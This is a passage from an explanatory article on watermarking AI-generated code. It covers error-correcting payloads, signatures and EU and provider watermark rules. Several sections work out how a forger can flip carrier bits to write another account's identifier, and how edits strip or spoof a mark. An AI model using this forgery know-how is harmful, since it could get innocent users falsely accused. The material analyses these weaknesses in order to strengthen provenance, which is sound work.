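These theorems also describe what happens as texts and keys grow, so they give no guarantee for a particular program with 60 carriers. In their paper on confidential codes, Wang and colleagues report that other researchers recovered part of the secret key of one of Christ and Gunn's constructions at practical sizes.

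### How much of this carries over to code?

Generation-time watermarks suffer most from the predictability of code. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves how this predictability limits its own scheme, the robust binary code watermark. The scheme turns each token into 16 to 18 bits, encodes some of the preceding bits as a codeword and steers the next bits towards that codeword. The detector decodes the later bits back into a message and counts how many of its bits match the message formed from the preceding bits. The error-correcting code therefore helps the detector recognise marked text but doesn't carry a user's identifier.

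If h is the average entropy of each generated bit, from 0 for certain to 1 for a coin toss, the expected share of bits that miss the codeword lies between

(1 − h)/2 and √(1 − h²)/2

At h = 0.9, 5% to 22% of the bits miss. At h = 0.5, 25% to 43% miss, and even at 25% no binary code can guarantee recovery of a large set of payloads. A token with one bit of entropy spread over 17 binary choices has h = 0.06, and at least 47% of its bits miss. Chao and colleagues tested their watermark on prose such as stories and book reports, which leaves a model far more freedom than a function that has to pass its tests.

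Post-hoc watermarks avoid these errors because they can set each carrier to either value after the model has finished. Lipton's mask and a codebook search would both work with names and code forms, and neither takes up any carriers. Golowich and Moitra's method fits less well because each carrier must encode one of 63 positions, which requires at least 63 possible values. A choice between a loop and a comprehension has only two. A variable name could have that many plausible synonyms, but editors change names the most.

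A search may help more if the decoder recognises which carriers someone has restyled. The typical file has 42 bits in its names and 22 in its code forms. If an editor converts every name to snake_case, the decoder can treat all 42 name bits as erasures, because a marked file would almost never look like that by chance. The (63,10) BCH code guarantees recovery from only 26 erasures. If the editor left the code forms alone, a keyed random code with a 10-bit payload would have only about a 0.02% chance that the 22 remaining bits also matched a wrong payload. With a 24-bit payload, about four accounts would fit those bits equally well, and no decoder could choose between them.

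## If a payload is recovered, does it prove who produced the code?

No, a recovered payload shows only that the carriers in a program hold a certain codeword, with at most a few bits flipped. It doesn't show who put the codeword there or who wrote the rest of the program. A BCH code has no secret, so anyone who knows the carriers and how to read them can work out a valid codeword for any account and write it into any program. Cryptographic keys can make forgery much harder, but most source files are too small to hold the extra bits they require.

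### Writing someone else's identifier

Suppose five functions like `count_passes` carry 0000110 10010101, the (15,7) codeword for account 0000110, and an editor wants it to decode to a different account. The nearest other codewords differ from this one in d = 5 bits, and the decoder corrects up to t = 2 errors. The editor can reach one of those accounts by flipping d − t = 3 well-chosen bits, because the decoder flips the other two.

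If the editor wants to blame a particular account, the number of flips depends on how far apart the two codewords are:

| Positions where the codewords differ | Accounts at this distance | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 3 |
| 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 6 |
| 9 | 30 | 7 |
| 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 15 | 1 | 13 |

Account 0001101, for example, has the codeword 0001101 00101010. It differs from the original in ten positions, so blaming that account takes eight flips.

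A forger can also start from an unmarked program. About half of its 15 carriers will already hold the right bits by chance, and the decoder corrects two wrong ones, so five or six changes are usually enough. Forgery would still be possible without error correction, which only saves the forger up to t changes.

An outsider can copy a codeword even if a secret permutation and mask prevent them from working one out. In the scheme by Choi and colleagues, the secret mapping depends only on the key, the number of carriers and the length of the codeword, so two files with the same numbers of variable names and code forms share a mapping. If one file is marked, someone can copy its payload into the other without learning the key by copying its naming styles and code forms in order.

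MATRIX has a different weakness. Every marked program reveals one linear equation about each row of an organisation's secret parity-check matrix. With 12 carriers, another organisation, which uses the same transformation rules, would normally be able to solve for the whole matrix from a dozen or so varied programs. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that insufficiently unique patterns could lead to "mistaken ownership claims".

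### Harmful edits that leave the mark intact

A genuine mark can also point to the wrong person. The marked version of `count_passes` selects scores with the test `s >= pass_mark`. If someone deletes the equals sign, students who score exactly the pass mark no longer count as passing. Under the example rules, `>` and `>=` both mean 0, so the decoder still returns 110 and has no error to correct. An investigator who used the payload to trace the fault would blame account 110, which received a correct program.

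The BCH guarantee depends on how many bits an edit flips, which has little to do with how much harm the edit does. Converting every name to snake_case is harmless but can destroy the payload. Deleting one character can break the program even though the payload stays intact.

Researchers who study watermarks in prose call this *piggyback spoofing*. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker turning watermarked praise into a harsh critique, and warns that the surviving watermark could lead to false accusations. *DualGuard* (2025) notes that robustness can "backfire" in this way, and proposes two watermark signals that agree in harmless text and diverge where someone has inserted malicious content. A one-character change to a program would probably be too small for this comparison to detect.

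### Finding the edited passages

An error-correcting code can also be used to locate edits instead of repairing them. *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) does this with a watermark embedded in prose as it is generated. It divides the text into blocks of eight tokens. The first seven tokens hold one bit each, and the eighth comes from a list of 150 words that mark the end of a block. The seven bits must satisfy both a Varshamov–Tenengolts condition, which is sensitive to insertions and deletions, and a Hamming condition, which is sensitive to bit flips. Only ten of the 128 possible strings satisfy both.

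The detector looks for the division into blocks that would require the fewest edits overall. At the strongest setting, it then flags every block whose bits are not one of the ten valid strings or whose end marker is missing. Flipping one or two bits in a block always gives an invalid string, because any two Hamming codewords differ in at least three positions.

Deng and colleagues tested this on answers to general questions, with random insertions, deletions and replacements. These results are for Qwen3-8B. Perplexity measures how poorly the model without a watermark predicts the text, so lower is better.

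| Watermark strength | Edited blocks flagged | Unedited blocks flagged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 23 |
| 5 | 52% | 21% | 32 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 7.5% | 67 |

Two other models did better at the strongest setting, with 99.8% of edited blocks flagged and false alarms below 1%. But this setting makes the text worse. In one answer, marathon runners have small frames "due to competitive modesty". Allowing many more words as end markers cut Qwen3's perplexity from 67 to 30, still about 15 times that of unmarked text.

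Deng and colleagues also had a language model make more realistic edits to 72 answers. At the strongest setting, the detector flagged 92% of the edited blocks and 9% of the unedited ones. In every edited block it missed, the new words happened to give the same bits as the old ones. The detector flagged 93% of the blocks with benign edits, such as grammar corrections, and 90% of those with malicious edits, such as false sources. A person therefore has to read the flagged passages and decide whether the edit matters.

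Nobody has shown that this works for code. A program is unlikely to keep working if a watermark distorts the model's choices this much, and an ordinary renaming would set off an alarm wherever the name appears. A post-hoc version would avoid the distortion, but it would check only the carriers, so it would miss the change from `>=` to `>`, which changes no carrier.

### Authentication tags

An *authentication tag* is a short string computed from a message and a secret key. The embedder stores the tag next to the payload, and the decoder recomputes it and compares the two. Someone without the key has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of guessing a 64-bit tag.

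The tag must depend on the program as well as the payload. If it covers only the payload, every program from account 110 has the same tag, and a forger can copy both together. But if it covers the exact program text, renaming one variable makes the tag invalid. A scheme could compute the tag from a standardised version of the program, with all names in one style and all code forms in their usual direction. The tag would then survive restyling but stop matching if someone changed `>=` to `>`. It would also stop matching after any harmless edit that replaced a variable's name with a different word or added a line.

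A 24-bit payload and a 64-bit tag together take 88 bits before any error correction. Across Choi and colleagues' five groups of human-written files, average capacity ranged from 35 to 202 bits, and only 5% of the files in the collection had room for 88 or more. In a 127-bit codeword, a BCH code can correct 21 flips if it protects the 24-bit payload alone. Adding the tag reduces that to five, with the (127,92) code as the best fit.

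A shorter tag may be good enough if forgers cannot test their guesses freely. A 15-bit tag and a 24-bit payload fit in the (63,39) code, which corrects four bit flips, compared with seven for the (63,24) code. A random guess would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing. Without the key, a forger can check a guess only by asking the provider, and Choi and colleagues suggest limiting each file to about three queries.

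Checking a tag requires the same key that made it, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. Choi and colleagues propose a central service that holds every provider's key and issues certificates naming the source of a file. An employee of that service, or anyone who broke into it, could write any provider's mark. Choi and colleagues consider a provider that registers a key under a false name. The service would reject its marks because the decoded name must match the name registered for the key. This check does not stop someone who holds the victim's own key.

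### Digital signatures

A *digital signature* avoids sharing the secret. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. A common signature format takes 512 bits, more than two and a half times the average capacity of files in Choi and colleagues' largest group.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* combines a signature with an error-correcting code in generated text. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, explain the basic design and its weakness:

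1. The model writes a block of text in the normal way.
2. The provider signs that block.
3. The model writes the next block with the signature hidden in it.
4. To check the text, the decoder reads the signature from the later block and tests it against the earlier one.

Error correction protects the hidden signature, but not the text it signs. If an editor changes one bit of the first block, the signature check fails even if the decoder recovers the signature perfectly. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes the same limitation and attributes it to the fragility of digital signatures.

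Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with one that tolerates small changes. They compute a hash, shorter than the block itself, that lets the verifier test whether another block differs from the original in only a limited number of positions. They then sign the hash and hide both the hash and its signature in the next block. An editor can change some of the signed text without breaking the check, but a forger cannot get the provider's signature accepted on a very different text.

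This gives a stronger guarantee than most tests of false positives. Earlier schemes generally guarantee *soundness*, which means that text written without any knowledge of the keys should not pass. Lin and colleagues prove *unforgeability*, which means that even an attacker who has the public key and has seen many marked texts cannot, with realistic computing power, produce text that passes unless it is close to something the model wrote. The guarantee does not cover the final block, because no later block holds its signature.

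A small edit can still do harm. If someone changed `>=` to `>`, this kind of signature would probably still accept the program because so little had changed. Lin and colleagues address the problem with *recoverability*, which lets the verifier reconstruct the original block from the edited one and the hash. An investigator would then see that the model had written `>=` and that someone had later changed it.

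The hash has to contain enough information to locate the changes, so it grows with the text. For a 1,000-bit block with up to 50 flips, the hash needs at least 280 bits in addition to the signature. The method handles replacements but not insertions or deletions, and it needs text that is less predictable than most code.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) also notes that text has too little room for signatures. It cites earlier work that found that marks can be robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable in principle, but that such marks are intractable in practice. It also mentions a proposal in which the provider switches at random between several secret keys, so that a genuine text matches only one key while a forgery assembled from many marked texts matches several.

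Even an unforgeable signature identifies only the holder of the private key. If a provider signs the statement "account 110 requested this code", an outsider can verify that the provider signed it. The outsider must still trust the provider that the request came from account 110, and someone other than the account's owner may have made it.

### One signature for a whole repository

A project with many files has more room. A bare 512-bit signature would fit in eight files of the size Choi and colleagues call typical, which have room for about 66 bits each. With error correction, it would take 22 files, each holding a 24-bit piece protected by the (63,24) code. The signature could cover a fingerprint of every file, so it would expose a change from `>=` to `>` in any of them.

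But all 22 pieces have to survive. If ordinary editing flips each bit with 5% probability, there is a 25% chance that at least one piece fails to decode. A second error-correcting code across the files could recover lost pieces, but it would need more files. Every legitimate update would also change the signed contents and require a new signature.

The greatest loss from splitting a 512-bit signature across files is that a copied file no longer proves anything by itself, since it holds only 24 of those bits. A project that stays together can keep its signature in a separate file, where it needs no carriers. A provider could put a short payload in each file to trace copies and use an ordinary signature for the complete project.

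### Proving a match without revealing the mark

An owner who reveals a watermark in court makes it easier for others to copy or remove. *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) describes RoSeMary, a post-hoc watermark that hides a 4-bit payload in each function. RoSeMary is meant to avoid this exposure by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

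An arbitrator uses an agreed neural network to turn the disputed program into a list of numbers. The owner then runs a secret decoder on those numbers and proves that the result differs from the owner's secret payload by no more than a set number of bits. The arbitrator learns only whether the two match. The 17 KB proof takes the owner about seven seconds to make and the arbitrator 119 milliseconds to check.

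The setup fixes the decoder in advance, so the owner cannot swap in another one during a dispute. But the payload remains a private input, and the proof does not tie it to anything the owner published earlier. The proven statement is therefore true of every program, because some 4-bit payload always matches the decoder's output. An outsider without the decoder cannot make the proof, but a dishonest owner could make one for code that somebody else wrote. To prevent this, the owner could publish a cryptographic commitment to the payload before any dispute, which would fix its value without revealing it. The proof would then have to use the committed payload.

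Even with a commitment, a short payload could still match by chance. RoSeMary's false-positive rate on unedited code is 5% to 7%, close to the 6% expected by chance with four bits. If the owner allows one wrong bit, random bits match 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used this looser test on C++ and Java programs after a language model had refactored them, and 30% of the unmarked programs matched. The proof shows that someone carried out the comparison correctly, but a match like this is still weak evidence of who produced the code.

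RoSeMary's guarantees also do not cover harmful edits that keep the mark. Zhang and colleagues leave those to controls on the verification service, such as query limits and audits.

### How much does a match count as evidence?

An investigator needs to know how often a match would occur if the suspect had not produced the code. The effect of a match on the odds is

odds after = odds before × (chance of a match if the suspect produced the code) / (chance of a match otherwise)

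On unedited Python programs, RoSeMary detected 98% of marked programs and falsely flagged about 6% of unmarked ones, so a match multiplies the odds that the suspect produced the code by about 16. If the chance was 1% before the test, a match raises it to 14%. On the refactored C++ programs, RoSeMary detected 66% of marked programs and falsely flagged 30% of unmarked ones, so a match raises a 1% chance to only 2.2%. These figures assume that nobody forged the mark.

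Several functions give better evidence than one. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 1.92 for a single function, above the 1.645 they require for significance at the 5% level. But a single function carries only four bits, and random bits would match all four 6.25% of the time, so even a perfect match is not significant at that level. Their formula uses a smooth approximation that does not suit so few bits. For five functions the score rises to 4.29, which corresponds to about 19 or 20 correct bits out of 20. Random bits would match in at least 19 places about once in 50,000 attempts.

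That calculation assumes that unmarked code yields random bits, which wasn't the case when Choi and colleagues rebuilt SrcMarker for Python. Its decoder always returns one of 16 payloads, so the average false-match rate is 6.25%. But it returned one particular payload for 27.6% of their smallest unmarked files. An account with that payload would face false accusations over such files more than four times as often as the average suggests. The false-attribution rate should therefore be calculated for the specific identifier in dispute.

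The number of identities searched matters just as much, because each account the investigator considers adds to the chance of a false match.

Suppose a provider uses the (63,24) code, has assigned all 16.8 million payloads and scans a million files. If 1,000 of them came from its models and 800 still have readable marks, the scan finds those 800 and about 1,100 false matches, so only 42% of the matches are correct. If the provider has assigned only 10,000 payloads and rejects the rest, it can expect fewer than one false match. Leaving most payloads unassigned therefore reduces false matches without using extra carriers, but it does not stop a forger who knows an assigned payload.

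The investigator also needs a test on unmarked code of the same kind, because writing habits affect the carriers. Choi and colleagues found no false matches in 1,750 unmarked files, and none in 1,750 marked files decoded with the wrong key. Finding no matches in 1,750 files means, with 95% confidence, that the false-match rate is below about one in 580. Their theoretical rate of one in 17 million may be right, but a test would need about 50 million unmarked files without a match to support it. All their files were solutions to programming-contest problems, so the results may not hold for a company's codebase with a strict style guide. The wrong-key test also does not cover someone who copies a mark made with the right key.

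The provider's generation logs can be the strongest additional evidence. Once a payload points to an account, the provider can look up what its model sent to that account and compare it with the disputed file. For the altered `count_passes`, the log would have `>=` where the file has `>`. If a complete, unaltered log contains nothing similar, the mark is probably a forgery or a chance match.

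## What do AI providers and the law now promise about marked code?

Neither EU law nor any major AI provider promises that an identifier in generated code will survive editing. EU law now requires providers to mark generated text, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced text watermarks that can indicate only that one of their models was probably involved. No major provider has disclosed using a BCH code or any multi-bit payload in the text or code its models write.

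### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The mark does not have to name the model version or the user. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

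The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) also list source code among the outputs outside the duty. The law firm William Fry explains that the guidelines treat code as a technical output, unlike content that could mislead human readers. The firm thinks the exclusion probably covers comments and docstrings (descriptions inside functions) but not separate documentation. On that reading, a coding tool that writes a program and a user manual would have to mark only the manual.

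### A robustness rule without numbers

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign must show it another way. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires a watermark in free-form text, meaning a plain string of characters, if it is at least 200 tokens long. The function `count_passes` has roughly 50 tokens, so even if the rule covered code, a copy of the whole function would be too short to need a watermark.

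The code of practice distinguishes two kinds of ordinary editing that a mark should withstand. "In-place modifications", such as replacing words, resemble bit flips. "Desynchronisation mechanisms" include inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. These can shift the later bits, as insertions and deletions do in a codeword. But the code of practice does not state how many replaced words or how much deleted text a mark must survive.

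Providers must also test their marks against deliberate copying, removal and modification, but each provider decides which attacks are plausible enough to test. Bontcheva and colleagues ask for "low error rates" without setting a maximum, and require robustness only as far as technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can rely on internal tests.

Two optional parts of the code of practice come closer to a payload. One encourages providers to record the company's name, the AI system and the time of generation, and allows them to add the model version. The other is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which provider's detector to use. Signposts are one of several ways for providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. A signpost could need only a few bits, but its method would be public, so a forger could probably write one too.

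### Claude's watermark in code

Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that adds the watermark as the model generates text. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into its Gemini models.

When several next words would be equally good, a language model normally uses a random number to choose among them. Claude's watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the previous few words. Someone with the key can check whether the words in a passage fit the choices that key would produce.

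The watermark covers the coding tool Claude Code and applies worldwide, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. But code contains less of it than most prose, because the watermark has no effect where only one token would work. Anthropic expects to use it where the wording is arbitrary, such as in comments, with a "negligible effect on the actual code". If most of the signal is in the comments, a function copied without them may contain almost none of it.

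The mark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The detector estimates the likelihood that Claude was involved and cannot distinguish code Claude wrote from code Claude heavily edited.

Anthropic expects that light editing will probably not remove the mark completely, but that replacing every word will. It warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other text can make the mark undetectable, and gives no detection rates for any of these.

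The method itself suggests why moderate editing does so much damage. Suppose each choice depends on the four preceding words, and an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word still counts as evidence only if it and the four words before it are all unchanged. The chance of that is

(3/4)⁵ = 24%

Replacing a quarter of the words would remove about three-quarters of the signal. Renaming a variable would do similar damage around every occurrence of the name.

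Most people cannot test for the mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media and independent researchers, and for companies that need to check their own Claude output. The code of practice allows such restrictions for free-form text until more reliable detectors emerge. Anyone with access must be able to download a signed test result that includes a hash of the text (a short fingerprint computed from it), so that others can confirm which version was tested.

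### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to add it to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. API customers worldwide can switch it on for some models.

It is unclear whether this includes source code. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) mentions code in its headline, while *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) refers to eligible "outputs". Codex produces both programs and explanations of them, and Rijo notes that OpenAI has not published its criteria for eligible output.

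The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply for access. OpenAI has kept the detector off the public web because it can miss watermarks and raise false alarms.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has announced some detection rates. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rate was "substantially lower" for mathematics, which allows less choice of words. Code also allows less choice, so its rate is probably lower too, but OpenAI has not announced it.

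Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a positive result still makes the odds that the text was marked 17 times higher. A negative result is weak evidence that the text was unmarked, because the detector misses 83% of marked passages edited this way. It lowers a 50% chance that a passage was marked only to 46%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

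### How these promises differ from a guarantee

A guarantee in the coding-theory sense states which changes the code tolerates, how many carriers it needs and how often decoding can fail. For provenance, it should also state how often the decoder names the wrong source. The (63,24) BCH code can be compared with the two providers' watermarks on each point:

| | (63,24) BCH code | Claude's watermark | textGrain |
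|---|---|---|---|
| What a match identifies | One of 16.8 million payloads | Claude | An OpenAI model |
| Changes it tolerates | Any seven flips, if every carrier keeps its place | "Light editing", probably | No guaranteed amount |
| Minimum size | 63 carriers | None announced | None announced |
| Missed marks | None within seven flips | No rate announced | About 20% of unedited 200-token psychology passages; 83% after a quarter of the words change |
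| False matches | 0.11% of files with random-looking carriers | No rate announced | 1% target |

At OpenAI's 1% false-alarm target, a scan of a million unmarked files would produce about 10,000 false alarms, compared with about 1,100 false matches for the BCH code. But OpenAI's detector is meant for checking a particular passage. Its false alarms wrongly link a text to OpenAI, while a false match on a payload could get a particular customer accused. Neither company's watermark encodes an account, so damage to the mark cannot turn one customer's identifier into another's.

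The BCH column is also incomplete as a promise about code, because it is given in bit flips and a single edit can flip many bits. A provider would have to translate the seven flips into something a user could check, such as three changes of naming style in a file of a certain size, and explain what happens when an edit adds or removes a carrier. Qu and colleagues came closer for prose by bounding the probability that a given number of text edits destroys the payload. No provider has published a comparable bound for programs.

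### Records outside the code

Some records kept outside the code can identify an account or a developer, which neither company's watermark does. They differ most in what happens when someone edits the code or copies part of it:

| Record | What it can show | After an edit | After someone copies one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file | The signature no longer matches | It stays behind |
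| Provider's log | What the model wrote, and perhaps for whom | The original remains available for comparison | A search may still find the original |
| Signed commit | Who signed that version of the project | The old version keeps its signature | It stays behind in the old project |

### Signed metadata

*Signed metadata* is information attached to a file together with a digital signature. The code of practice requires it for formats that can hold metadata, such as images and PDFs. Anthropic uses C2PA, an open industry standard, to attach a signed label to supported files, including PNG and JPEG images. The label shows that Claude made or processed the file but does not identify the user.

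As Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge, free-form text cannot carry metadata. This limit applies to an ordinary Python file, which is plain text. A provider could put the signature in a separate file, but it would no longer verify after any change to the program, even to its spacing, and someone who copied only the program would leave the signature behind.

Metadata can also be lost by accident. OpenAI warns that uploading, downloading, editing, converting or sharing a file can strip it. For images, OpenAI adds a watermark so that some signal remains if the metadata is lost. A signed program could also carry a watermark, but it would have the weaknesses described above.

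### Provider logs

A provider's log is the only one of these records that an editor outside the company cannot normally access. Renaming every variable in a program does not change the logged copy. But an investigator still has to find that copy among many similar functions, which gets harder the more the program has been edited.

Under the code of practice, logging is optional and is not a sufficient mark by itself. A provider that uses logs to mark output must log only the model's output, let users control what is stored, and delete the data after a limited time. Such a log could confirm that the model wrote a function without showing which account requested it. It could also be deleted before anyone discovers a vulnerability. A model that runs on the user's own computer may leave no provider log.

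### Signed commits

A *commit* is a saved version of a project in Git. The digital signature on a signed commit covers the exact contents of every file in that version, along with the author's name, the message and a reference to the previous commit. Changing `>=` to `>` in one file would create a new version that the old signature does not cover. The old commit remains valid, so an investigator with the full history can see when the change was added and whose key signed it.

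The signature proves that someone with the key approved this version, but not that they wrote the code. A developer can sign a model's output as their own work. If the message credits an AI tool as co-author, the signature prevents anyone from changing that credit unnoticed, but the credit may have been false from the start. An AI provider would give stronger evidence by signing its tool's commits with its own key, because a developer could not produce that signature alone.

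Signed commits also depend on people preserving the history. Combining several commits into one creates a new commit without the original signatures, although whoever combines them can sign the result. Copying `count_passes` into another project breaks its link to the signed history. If an investigator finds the original project, that history can show that the function existed there earlier, but not how the copy reached the second project.
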